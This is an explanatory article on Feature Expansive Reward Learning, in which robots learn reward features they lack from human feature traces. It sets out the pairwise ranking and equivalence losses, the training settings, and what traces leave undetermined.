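# Learning missing reward features from human feature traces

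## What goes wrong when a robot's reward lacks a feature?

Reward learning is used when nobody has fully specified a robot's goals. The robot observes what people do, infers a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) and plans the movements that score highest. In much of this work, an engineer lists the features in advance. Each feature measures one aspect of the task, such as the height of the robot's hand above a table, and the robot learns from people only how much each feature matters. This approach fails when a person cares about something that is not on the list.

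Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and its reward has only two features, the height of the hand above the table and the orientation of the cup. The planned path passes over a laptop, and the laptop's owner, who doesn't want coffee above the keyboard, pushes the arm to one side. The robot has to infer something from the push, but neither of its features involves the laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), by Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, uses this example. It proposes that the person teach the robot the missing feature directly through feature traces, which are movements of the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak.

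### Features, weights and the reward

A state is the set of numbers that describe the scene at one moment, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through during the task. A feature takes a state and returns a single number. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use features that are never negative. The number is high where the feature is strongly present and close to zero where it is absent. For example, a laptop feature would be high with the cup right over the keyboard and would fall as the cup moved away.

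An engineer who anticipates laptops can write such a feature in one line. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines one that equals L minus the distance to the laptop within a radius L of it, and zero farther away.

Each feature φᵢ has a weight θᵢ, a number that fixes how much the feature counts and in which direction. The usual reward is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum of the features, added up over the trajectory τ:

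$$R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi_i(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \Phi_i(\tau)$$

Here Φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over all the states s in the trajectory. Suppose the robot records ten states and carries the cup 0.3 metres above the table in each of them. The height total is 3, and with a height weight of −1 it contributes −3 to the reward. A path at 0.1 metres contributes −1, so the robot prefers the lower path. (Some papers in this line of work speak of costs, which the robot minimises. That flips the signs and changes nothing else.)

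A feature that is not on the list acts like one whose weight is fixed at zero, and no evidence can change that weight. Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice of features limits what the robot can learn no matter how flexible the function on top of them is, so the problem is not specific to linear sums. A large neural network that receives only height and orientation gives the same score to two states that agree in both, even if the cup is over the laptop in one and half a metre away in the other.

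### Demonstrations, corrections and the noisily rational person

The robot does not know what the person wants, so it has to estimate the weights from what the person does. In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand while its motors only cancel gravity. In a correction, the person changes what the robot is already doing, typically by pushing it.

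Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a trajectory and looks for a reward that would make it a good one, whereas ordinary planning looks for a good trajectory given a reward. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) cites Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control among the method's roots. The paper also gives a reason to learn a reward instead of copying the movement. If a person corrects the robot towards one table, a robot that learns a reward from the correction will keep closer to a second table too.

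Standard robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance and don't learn from it. The arm yields like a spring and returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward weights. A push lasts only a moment, so they spread its effect smoothly along the rest of the planned path and treat the deformed path as the one the person wanted. They then move the weights in the direction of the difference in feature totals between the two paths. In their user study, people needed less effort and less contact time to correct the learning robot than the springy one on all three tasks, one of which was to keep away from a laptop. But the learning robot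 already had a laptop feature, and the paper explicitly assumes that the relevant features are given.

Pushes and demonstrations are never perfect, so the robot also needs a model of how people err. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, in which a person picks a trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}{\int e^{\beta R_\theta(\bar\tau)}\, d\bar\tau}$$

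The integral runs over every trajectory the person could have chosen and makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real robot arm. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories.

β sets how closely behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best trajectory. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one of the two has to be fixed. The common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, sets β to 1. The 2020 paper instead keeps the weight vector at length one and estimates β, which can then measure how well the robot's features explain what the person did.

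If the person chooses between just two trajectories, A and B, the integral shrinks to two terms. The result is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

For a given β, the probability of choosing trajectory A over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. With β = 1, that probability is 50 per cent if the rewards are equal, about 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent if it is higher by 3.

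The robot then learns by finding the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. With a linear reward, the fit converges when the model's expected feature totals equal the average totals in the demonstrations. The robot with two features matches only the height and orientation totals, so it can fit both perfectly and still carry the cup over the laptop.

### How a push about the laptop turns into a lesson about height

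Suppose the owner's sideways push also makes the hand dip a little, as pushes on a heavy arm tend to do. Compared with the planned path, the pushed path has the same orientation total, a height total lower by 0.5, and a laptop total (which the robot cannot see) lower by 4. The owner's true weights are 0 for height and −1 for the laptop, so the pushed path is better for them by 4. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 gives their choice a probability of 98 per cent.

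The robot cannot represent that explanation. With a height weight of 0, both paths score the same and the push has a probability of 50 per cent. A height weight of −2 raises this to 73 per cent, and a weight of −6 raises it to 95. The robot therefore treats the push as good evidence that the owner wants the cup low. (A real update also has a term that keeps the weights near their old values, so the height weight changes less, but in the same direction.) The robot plans again, and the new path still crosses the laptop, with the coffee now closer to the keyboard. If the hand had risen during the push, the robot would have learned to carry the cup higher, and if the hand had stayed exactly level, the robot would have learned nothing and crossed the laptop again next time.

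*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mistake with a different missing feature. A person pushes the arm because it comes too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it registers a change in the distance to the table and learns to move closer to the table. In one study, twelve people pushed an arm carrying a cup to change one named aspect of its motion. Even when the robot had no feature for that aspect, the features it did have changed by a non-negligible amount, which left room for the same mistake. In a second study, also with twelve people, a robot that treated every push as a correction to its existing features did significantly worse on tasks with a missing feature than one that gave less weight to pushes those features could not explain. The two did about equally well when no feature was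 missing.

Repeated pushes may not correct the error. In an example from the 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues, a person keeps pushing the arm to hold the cup upright, but the robot's only feature is distance to the table. The robot learns unintended weights for that feature, and its path starts to oscillate.

Demonstrations can also mislead the robot. In the same paper, twelve people guided the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. This time the robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but none for the body. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to keep clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. This is arguably the worse of the two cases, because the wrong explanation fits well and nothing in that one demonstration reveals the error.

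Two obvious repairs do not solve the problem. One is to have the robot keep a probability for every possible set of weights instead of a single best guess. That helps when the evidence is thin, but the probabilities add up to one even when none of the candidates is right, as happens when a feature is missing. The other repair comes from the work of Losey and colleagues on clumsy pushes, which change several features when the person means to change one. Their robot updates only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. This is sensible when the robot's list of features is complete, but if the feature the person meant is missing, the robot can only update some other feature.

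### Write every feature, learn from raw state, or ask

The older remedy is for the designer to write a better list of features by hand. Good features let the robot learn from very little human input, because it has only a handful of weights to estimate. But the designer of a household robot does not know what the owner keeps on the desk or how they feel about it, and Bobu and colleagues consider a complete list impossible for most real tasks. Even a single feature can take a lot of trial and error if it has to capture something complicated. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a similar problem for robots that learn from comparisons between trajectories. Engineers typically code the features by hand, and a poor set gives a model that misses what the user prefers or fails at the task.

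Listing every imaginable feature isn't a safe option either. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers, that irrelevant features introduce spurious correlations. Each extra feature adds another possible explanation for a person's push on the robot.

The second remedy does without a list of features. In deep inverse reinforcement learning, a neural network is trained on demonstrations of the task. It takes the raw state, meaning the unprocessed positions of joints and objects, and returns a reward, so it has to form any features that matter internally. In principle no feature is missing, because the input includes the laptop's position. But a flexible network can explain the same demonstrations with many different rewards. If the owner guides the cup around the laptop once, the network may fit a reward for avoiding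 laptops, but Bobu and colleagues note that a reward for keeping the cup upright or following curved paths would explain the movement just as well. Only more demonstrations, and varied ones, can separate these rewards, and the learned reward may be badly wrong far from the demonstrated states. According to the 2024 review, systems that learn straight from raw observations can need thousands of demonstrations per task to work well across a wide range of conditions.

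As a middle ground, some earlier methods built features from the demonstrations, for example by combining simple hand-written components with logical "and", or by growing regression trees over a base set of features. An engineer still had to supply the components, so these methods reduced the first problem but didn't solve it.

Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan attribute the weakness of the raw-state approach to its reliance on demonstrations. A demonstration is meant to convey the whole reward, so it carries information about any one feature only indirectly. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the robot stops and asks for feature traces when its existing features explain a push poorly. It learns the missing feature from the traces, adds it to its list, and then goes back to the push to work out the weights. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* was posted as a preprint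 in June 2020 and published at the Human-Robot Interaction conference in 2021. A longer article by Bobu and colleagues, published in the International Journal of Robotics Research in 2022, added the case of a robot that starts with no features.

This moves some of the work from the engineer to the user, who has to know which aspect of the task they were correcting and be able to show it separately from the rest. The 2022 article treats it as fair to assume that users know what they were correcting, since they have only just stepped in to fix it. Whether they can show it separately depends on the feature. Distance from a laptop is easy to show by moving an arm, but slowing down near objects, an example from the same article, may be much harder.

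## What does a person do when giving a feature trace?

To give a feature trace for the laptop, a person holds the arm so the cup is right above the keyboard, starts recording, and pulls the arm sideways until the cup is as far away as they would like. Then they do the same from another height or in another direction. A trace doesn't have to accomplish any part of the task, so the cup's intended destination doesn't matter.

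### The definition and its two assumptions

Bobu and colleagues define a trace ξ as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature φ never increases:

$$\phi(s_i) \ge \phi(s_j) \quad \text{for all } i < j$$

By default, the robot also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value in the domain and ends at its lowest. On the 0 to 1 scale in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, traces start at about 1 and end at about 0. This assumption lets the robot compare separate traces. Without it, the robot could infer that the feature's value decreases along each trace, but not whether two traces start at the same value.

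Real traces meet these conditions only roughly, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge of the traces from their own experiments. The interface only has to provide a way to put states in order, so the person can push a small arm by hand, steer a large one remotely or drag a simulated one.

Because a trace starts at the top, the person often has to put the robot in exactly the kind of state they don't want, such as over the laptop, in front of someone's face, or holding a cup upside down. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, count this as a drawback of giving traces on a physical robot, and they built a virtual arm that people can move into such states safely. It can be hard to tell whether the hand is directly over the laptop when it is high above the table, so they also drew a translucent column above the virtual laptop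 as a guide.

But these unwanted states are useful for learning. A good demonstration never passes over the laptop, so it contains no direct evidence about the feature's values there. Bobu and colleagues give this as one reason traces can help.

### Why the person orders states instead of scoring them

The robot could instead show the person a state, ask for a number for how strong the feature is there, and fit a function to the answers. Bobu and colleagues reject this because the robot would need a very large set of labelled states, and because people are unreliable when they have to put precise numbers on their preferences. Suppose two people score a cup 12 centimetres from the middle of the laptop and another cup 18 centimetres away. One might answer 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 0.9 and 0.2, but both would agree that the first cup is closer.

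The person only has to put states in order, and a single movement orders many of them. Traces in the article's reward-learning experiments averaged 31 states. Any two states in a trace form an ordered pair, so a trace of that length gives the network 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons to train on. Many of them are nearly redundant, since neighbouring states may differ by only a centimetre, but the person doesn't have to make any of them separately.

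Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, addressed the same weakness differently. They taught a robot relations between objects, such as "near" and "above", and kept numerical labels but allowed only 0 and 1, reasoning that users may struggle with values in between. A network trained on these labels can still predict intermediate values. Each label is quick to give, especially when the robot picks the state, but it covers only that state.

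### How the experimenters taught six features

Bobu and colleagues tested their method on six features with a seven-joint JACO arm. For each feature, they wrote a formula as the ground truth, decided what an informative set of traces would look like, and then themselves gave the traces.

| Feature | Ground truth | Each trace starts | Each trace ends | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | High above the table | At the table | Starting position |
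| Cup upright | 1 minus the cosine of the cup's tilt | With the cup upside down | With the cup upright | Starting pose of the arm |
| Laptop | 0.3 m minus the horizontal distance to the laptop, never below 0 | Above the middle of the laptop | 0.3 m away | Direction and height |
| Laptop in a new place | The same | The same | The same | Also the laptop's position |
| Distance from a person | Like the laptop, but reaching farther in front than at the side | Right in front of the person | On an imagined ellipse around them | Direction, and length with it |
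| Between two objects | High above either object, lower between them | Above an object or between the two | Usually clear of both | Several types of trace |

The table feature needs the least planning. The teacher lifts the hand and brings it down to the surface from a few different places. These places don't have to cover the whole workspace, but they do need to vary, because ten copies of one trace provide no more information than one. The cup feature involves rotation instead of distance. Its value is 0 when the cup is upright, 1 when it lies on its side and 2 when it is upside down. The teacher can lower it by moving the arm or by turning only the hand.

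The laptop feature has the same form as the hand-written one described earlier, with a radius of 0.3 metres. It depends only on horizontal distance, so a cup half a metre above the keyboard still counts as fully over the laptop. The teacher shows that height doesn't matter by starting traces at several heights, which works because the robot assumes that all traces start at the same feature value. Traces that move away in several directions show that the feature decreases on every side.

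The robot also treats the point where the teacher stops as the feature's minimum. If the teacher stops at 0.2 metres, the robot learns that 0.2 metres is as good as a metre. Ngui and colleagues saw a related effect when they reproduced the person feature in 2024. Their learned features covered a wider area than the ground truth, which they attributed to the human wanting the robot to stay farther away than the formula required.

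In the fourth task, the laptop is somewhere during testing that it never was during teaching. The teacher therefore moves the laptop between traces and starts each trace above its current position. Bobu and colleagues collected 40 traces for this feature, 40 for the space between two objects, and 20 for each of the other features.

The person feature treats the front and the sides differently:

$$\phi_{\text{person}} = \max\left\{0.3 - \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{d_{\text{front}}}{3}\right)^2 + d_{\text{side}}^2},\ 0\right\}$$

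Dividing the distance in front by 3 stretches the zone in that direction. The feature is 0 at 0.3 metres to the side, but in front it is still 0.2 at that distance and reaches 0 only at 0.9 metres. The teacher shows this difference through the length of the traces, moving the arm farther when pulling it back in front of the person than when pulling it to the side.

### A high value usually marks something to avoid

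The feature names can be misleading. The laptop feature is high when the hand is close to the laptop, but the table feature is high when the hand is far from the table. All six features are high in states that the experimenters wanted the robot to avoid. They wanted the robot to carry the cup low, so a trace for the table feature starts with the hand far above the table.

The robot cannot learn from a trace alone whether the feature is good or bad. It learns this afterwards from a correction or a demonstration, which it uses to determine the sign of the feature's weight. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes feature traces as a purely supplementary form of feedback.

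The teacher could equally well teach closeness to the table, starting at the surface and lifting the hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, closeness is 1 minus distance, so using it with the sign of the weight reversed would leave the ranking of any two paths with the same number of states unchanged. But the teacher must use the same direction for every trace of a feature. If half the traces went up and half went down, the feature would have to be both highest and lowest at the surface.

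### Start and end percentages

Sometimes the teacher needs to start a trace in a state where the feature is only partly present. Bobu and colleagues therefore let the teacher give optional percentages for the start and end of a trace, where 0 is the feature's lowest value and 100 is its highest. The defaults are 100 for the start and 0 for the end. A start of 30 means that the first state lies 30 per cent of the way from the lowest value to the highest.

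Of the six features, only "between objects" requires values other than the defaults. The teacher wants the hand to stay away from the space above either object and, less strongly, to avoid passing between the two. Traces that begin above an object and move straight outwards can use the defaults. If the teacher starts on the line between the objects and pulls the hand away at a right angle, the robot would learn from the default start of 100 that the gap is as bad as the space above the objects. So the teacher gives a lower number, perhaps 80. The teacher can also move the hand along the line between the objects and give the start and the end the same percentage, since the definition of a trace allows equal values.

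The article also describes a trace that starts above one object, moves towards the other and then turns off to the side. It runs from the highest value to the lowest, so the defaults are enough. On its own, though, it shows only that the gap ranks somewhere between the two extremes, while a percentage shows where. (The formula printed in the article doesn't match this description. It multiplies the distance from the line by 0.8, which makes the feature as high on the line as above the objects. Presumably the 0.8 was meant to scale the feature's value there.)

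Percentages also help when no single trace that falls from the highest value to the lowest can cover all the states that matter. Suppose someone wants the robot to hand them things from half a metre away and dislikes it being closer or farther away. If the feature measures how far the robot's hand is from that ideal distance, its value is 1 at a distance of 1.5 metres, 0 at half a metre and 0.5 right next to the person. A trace that starts at 1.5 metres and moves inwards has to stop at half a metre, because the feature rises again after that. The teacher can cover the remaining space with traces that start next to the person at 50 per cent and move outwards. They could also teach "too close" and "too far" as two features, each with the default values.

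The drawback is that the person has to give numbers again, which traces were meant to avoid. They give at most two per trace instead of one for every state, but a poor guess for the starting value still misplaces the whole trace on the feature's scale.

### What a trace cannot easily express

Some preferences concern how a robot moves, such as slowing down near objects. Bobu and colleagues limit features to functions of the state, not actions, and the raw state in their experiments contains positions and orientations but no speeds, so no set of traces could have taught their arm to slow down. An engineer could add speed to the state, but the person would then have to control speed and distance together so that the feature's value kept falling.

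Moving the arm also can't show how objects should be placed relative to one another, for example that a cup should be kept away from a laptop on the same table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the objects instead. They also added a "no preference" trace, along which the feature should stay constant. They taught a robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup by giving ordinary traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. Two of their three models brought the error for the closed cup close to zero. The original FERL network learned the same feature for both cups, because its input doesn't include whether a cup is open.

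Sudden boundaries are a problem for a different reason. For a rule that the hand must never go past the edge of the table, the feature is 1 beyond the edge and 0 inside it, so a trace across the edge satisfies the definition. But the robot receives only an ordered list of states, which doesn't show whether the feature dropped sharply or declined gradually. Training favours values that keep falling along the trace, which tends to turn the drop into a slope. The teacher could give many short traces that start just outside the edge and end just inside it, but this is a lot of work. Bobu and colleagues concede that people might find discontinuous features such as constraints cumbersome to teach.

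As a remedy, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot choose where traces start. It could fit several networks to the traces it already has and ask for a new trace from a state where the networks disagree. The 2022 article only proposes this, but the 2021 work with labels of 0 and 1 used a similar idea. There, the robot asked about states where its current prediction was 0.5, on the boundary between the two labels. This should suit a constraint, but they tested it on graded relations, such as nearness cut off beyond 0.3 metres, and the person gave labels instead of traces.

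Abstract concerns such as comfort are probably the hardest case. Someone may know that the robot makes them uneasy but not know which state to start a trace from. Bobu and colleagues suggest combining traces with other structured input here, but they don't work out a method. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 review by Bobu, Peng and colleagues, lists some kinds of input that researchers have yet to explore fully. A person could rank behaviours by how strongly they express a feature, describe the feature in words, or pick it out by looking at it.

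In *SIRL* (2023), people judge which of the robot's trajectories are similar, and the robot learns from their answers what matters to them, so they don't have to isolate a feature. That might work better for comfort, since nobody has to find a state of maximum discomfort and move steadily away from it. However, people had some trouble analysing the trajectories in the study's interface.

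## How does a neural network turn traces into a feature?

The robot needs a function that takes any state, including states the person never showed it, and returns a number for the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues use a small neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Traces don't include target values for the outputs, so they have to build the loss from comparisons between states.

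### Ordered pairs

The robot first pairs each state in a trace with every later state in that trace. Since the feature falls along a trace, the earlier state of each pair should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states gives 465 pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650.

For each pair, the network's two outputs give a probability that the first state ranks above the second:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_\psi(s'))}}$$

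Here φ_ψ(s) is the network's output for state s, ψ stands for all of its parameters, and s ≻ s′ means that s has the higher feature value. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the feature values of two states in place of the rewards of two trajectories. The ordering loss takes the negative natural logarithm of this probability for each pair and adds up the results:

$$L_{\text{ord}}(\psi) = -\sum_{(s,s') \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{ord}}} \log P(s \succ s')$$

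𝒯_ord is the set of ordered pairs from all the traces, each with the earlier state first. Suppose the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1. The probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the loss for the pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the values were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

The loss also determines how hard each training step pushes the two values apart. The strength is 1 minus the probability, so it is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.27 for the pair in the right order. Once the earlier state is ahead by 3, the strength drops to 0.05. Training therefore mostly adjusts pairs that are still in the wrong order or have nearly equal values.

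An unsteady hand has little effect on this loss. If two neighbouring states in a trace are in the wrong order, only one of the 465 pairs is wrong, and the others still order both states correctly relative to the rest of the trace.

Pairwise losses like this one predate feature traces. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network, RankNet, with a probabilistic ranking loss and tested it on data from a commercial search engine. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same pairwise loss is the standard way to train a reward model for a language model, using comparisons between two answers to a prompt. FERL compares two states from one movement, and its network learns a feature instead of a reward.

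### Why the starts and ends need ties

The ordering loss compares states only within a trace. For example, the network's values could fall from 5 to 3 as the cup moves away from the laptop in one trace, and from 2 to 0 in another. Every pair within each trace would be ordered correctly, but a cup right above the laptop at the start of the second trace would get a lower value (2) than a cup well clear of it at the end of the first (3).

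To line the traces up, the robot relies on the assumption that all of them start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. It pairs each trace's start with every other trace's start, and each end with every other end. N traces give N(N − 1)/2 pairs of starts and as many pairs of ends, so ten traces give 90 equivalence pairs in total. The network should be unable to tell which state in such a pair ranks higher, so the equivalence loss counts both possible orders:

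$$L_{\text{equiv}}(\psi) = -\sum_{(s,s') \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{equiv}}} \left[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\right]$$

𝒯_equiv is the set of equivalence pairs. If the two values in a pair are equal, both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 2 log 2, or 1.39. This is the minimum, because any gap between the values raises one of the two terms by more than it lowers the other. The table gives both losses for a single pair.

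| First value minus second | Probability that the first ranks higher | Ordering loss | Equivalence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.10 |

In the two-trace example, the starting values differ by 3, and so do the ending values. Each of these equivalence pairs adds 3.10 to the loss, and training can reduce that to 1.39 by shifting one trace's values to match the other's. Bobu and colleagues also tried the more obvious choice of penalising the squared difference between the two values, but it gave worse features.

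The conference version, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, multiplies the equivalence loss by one half. The loss then has a minimum of 0.69 and is the same as the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no prediction whose correct answer is 0.5.

### Balancing the two losses

The network minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L(\psi) = L_{\text{ord}}(\psi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{equiv}}(\psi)$$

λ sets how much an equivalence pair counts relative to an ordered pair. With ten traces of 31 states, there are 4,650 ordered pairs and only 90 equivalence pairs, a ratio of about 52 to 1. Bobu and colleagues report that this imbalance can leave training stuck at a solution where different traces start and end at clearly different values. They therefore put five copies of each equivalence pair into the training data and set λ to 10. Each equivalence pair then counts 50 times as much as an ordered pair,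 which brings the total weight of the 90 pairs to 4,500, almost the same as that of the 4,650 ordered pairs.

The article does not derive these settings from the counts, and the balance does not hold for other numbers of traces. Ordered pairs increase in proportion to the number of traces, while equivalence pairs increase roughly with the square of that number. With four traces of 31 states, the ordered pairs have about three times the total weight of the equivalence pairs (1,860 to 600). With 40 traces, the equivalence pairs have about four times the weight of the ordered pairs (78,000 to 18,600). The balance also depends on the recording rate, because doubling the number of states recorded along the same movement roughly quadruples the number of ordered pairs, even though the person has shown nothing new.

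The extra weight on ties also makes a badly placed start much more harmful than a wobble in the middle of a trace. If one of ten traces starts 10 centimetres to the side of the laptop's centre, the robot ties that state to nine correct starts, and each of those wrong ties counts 50 times as much as an ordered pair.

### The network and its training

Bobu and colleagues use a network with two layers of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The output passes through a softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which turns any number z into a positive one and has no upper limit. The network has about 6,000 parameters when its input is the positions of the joints and objects (27 numbers). Ten traces contain only 310 states, so many different parameter settings could order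 all of those states correctly.

Training starts from random parameters and runs for 100 epochs, or passes through all the pairs. The network processes 32 pairs per update, so ten traces with the copied ties give about 160 updates per epoch and 16,000 in all. The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001. A weight decay of 0.001 also pulls the parameters gently towards zero. The team tried a few settings but did not tune them extensively.

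The raw outputs have no natural scale. One feature might run from 0 to 2 and another from 0 to 50, and a reward weight of the same size would then mean very different things for the two. The robot therefore keeps track of the highest and lowest outputs over the training data and rescales:

$$\hat\phi(s) = \frac{\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_{\min}}{\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min}}$$

The rescaled feature ranges from 0 to 1 on the training states, but its values on other states can be below 0 or above 1.

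The article says that this rescaling happens every epoch, but not whether the losses use the values before or after it. If they use the rescaled values, which lie between 0 and 1, two values can differ by at most 1. The probability for an ordered pair could then never exceed 0.73, even for a cup right above the laptop and one well clear of it, and the loss for the pair could never fall below 0.31. The network could still learn the right order, since training on the pairs would keep moving its values in the right direction.

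The losses seem more likely to use the raw outputs. The algorithm returns the normalised feature as its last step, and the stated purpose of normalising is to make the later reward weights comparable. The robot also needs an up-to-date range during training for the start and end percentages, which would explain why it tracks the extremes every epoch. However, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* defines the network's output as a number between 0 and 1, which suggests that the losses use normalised outputs.

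### How the start and end percentages enter

Bobu and colleagues write the teacher's optional start and end percentages as fractions, v₀ and vₙ. The robot adjusts the values of the first and last states before it compares them with those of other traces:

$$\phi_\psi(s_0)' = \phi_\psi(s_0) + (1 - v_0)\,(\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min})$$

$$\phi_\psi(s_n)' = \phi_\psi(s_n) - v_n\,(\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min})$$

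Suppose the network's outputs currently run from 0 to 5, and a trace starts at 30 per cent. The robot adds 70 per cent of the range, or 3.5, to that start's value. The loss for tying it to an ordinary start at 5 is then lowest when the unadjusted value is 1.5, which is 30 per cent of the range. For a trace that ends at 30 per cent, the robot subtracts 1.5 from the end's value, so the loss for tying it to an ordinary end at 0 is also lowest when the unadjusted value is 1.5. With the defaults of 100 per cent for the start and 0 per cent for the end, the robot adds and subtracts nothing.

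The conference version uses ratings from 0 to 10 and shifts the values by fixed amounts, which produces the same differences as the 2022 formula when the feature's range is 1. The 2022 formula bases the shifts on the network's own range, so they grow as the outputs spread out during training.

Traces along which the feature should stay level, such as those along the line between two objects, cause a problem. The teacher gives the start and end of such a trace the same percentage, but the percentages adjust only the ties. As written, the ordering loss still pushes the earlier state up and the later one down in every ordered pair in the trace, because a level pair has a loss of 0.69 and any drop in value from the earlier state to the later one reduces that loss. The ties at the two ends resist this, but a teacher could avoid the conflict by recording the same line in both directions, so that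 the pushes cancel. Ngui, McBeth and Amato added "no preference" traces in 2026 for this kind of case.

### What the traces leave undetermined

On a scale from 0 to 1, the laptop feature is 1 above the laptop's centre, 0.5 at 15 centimetres from it and 0 at 30. Its square is also 1 at the centre and 0 at 30 centimetres, but 0.25 at 15. Both functions rank all states in the same order and agree at the starts and ends of the traces, so the traces fit both equally well. The same is true of the square root and any other curve that keeps decreasing from 1 to 0 over those 30 centimetres.

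Bobu and colleagues do not discuss which of these shapes the network learns, but their loss can favour one shape over another because of where the robot recorded the states. For example, a trace might have just three states, at 0, 15 and 30 centimetres from the centre. The plain feature gives them the values 1, 0.5 and 0, and the three ordered pairs have a total loss of 1.261. The square gives them 1, 0.25 and 0, with a slightly higher loss of 1.276. If the middle state is instead about 9 centimetres from the centre, the plain feature gives it 0.71 and the square gives it 0.5. The square then has the lower loss, even though the person feels the same about the laptop in both cases.

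The first steps of training also push the values toward even spacing. An untrained network gives all states roughly the same value, so every ordered pair pushes its earlier state up and its later state down with a strength of 0.5. In a trace of 31 states, the first state is the earlier one in all 30 of its pairs, so it gets a total upward push of 15. The second state gets a net upward push of 14, the middle state gets none, and the last gets a downward push of 15. If each value could move independently, the values would spread out in equal steps. The network can't do this because nearby states share most of their inputs, but the pairs still push it in that direction.

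If the robot records states at regular intervals, the shape of the learned feature depends on how fast the person's hand moves. A hand moving at constant speed gives a feature that falls linearly with distance. A hand that moves slowly near the laptop and faster farther out leaves more states near the laptop, so the feature falls more steeply there. The true laptop feature is linear out to 0.3 metres, and the true table and person features are linear along a straight trace. Moving at constant speed will therefore give about the right shape in these tests, so they provide less evidence about how well the method learns features that follow other curves.

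The unanswered question about rescaling matters here because, if the losses use values confined to the range from 0 to 1, even spacing no longer minimizes the ordering loss for a long trace. For 31 states whose values can vary freely within that range, the ordering loss is lowest when the first 12 values are 1, the last 12 are 0, and the middle seven are in between. Training might stop well short of that, but the loss would still push the values towards a step instead of a steady slope.

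Separate traces leave even more room for error, because the robot never compares the middle of one trace with the middle of another. The network could learn the feature itself to the left of the laptop and its square to the right, with a gradual change in between. A cup 15 centimetres to the left would get 0.5, and a cup 12 centimetres to the right would get 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The network would then rank the cup closer to the laptop as safer, so it would have the order of the states wrong as well as the shape, without violating any ordered pair or tie from traces that run straight outwards. More traces in more directions don't rule out this error by themselves, but a trace that crosses from one side to the other could.

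The Bradley-Terry model's probabilities depend on how far apart two values are, so comparisons could in principle determine the feature's shape. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons between trajectories reveal only which one is better, whereas comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors also reveal by how much. The extra information comes from how often people make mistakes, so the same pair has to come up many times, and the mistakes have to follow the model.

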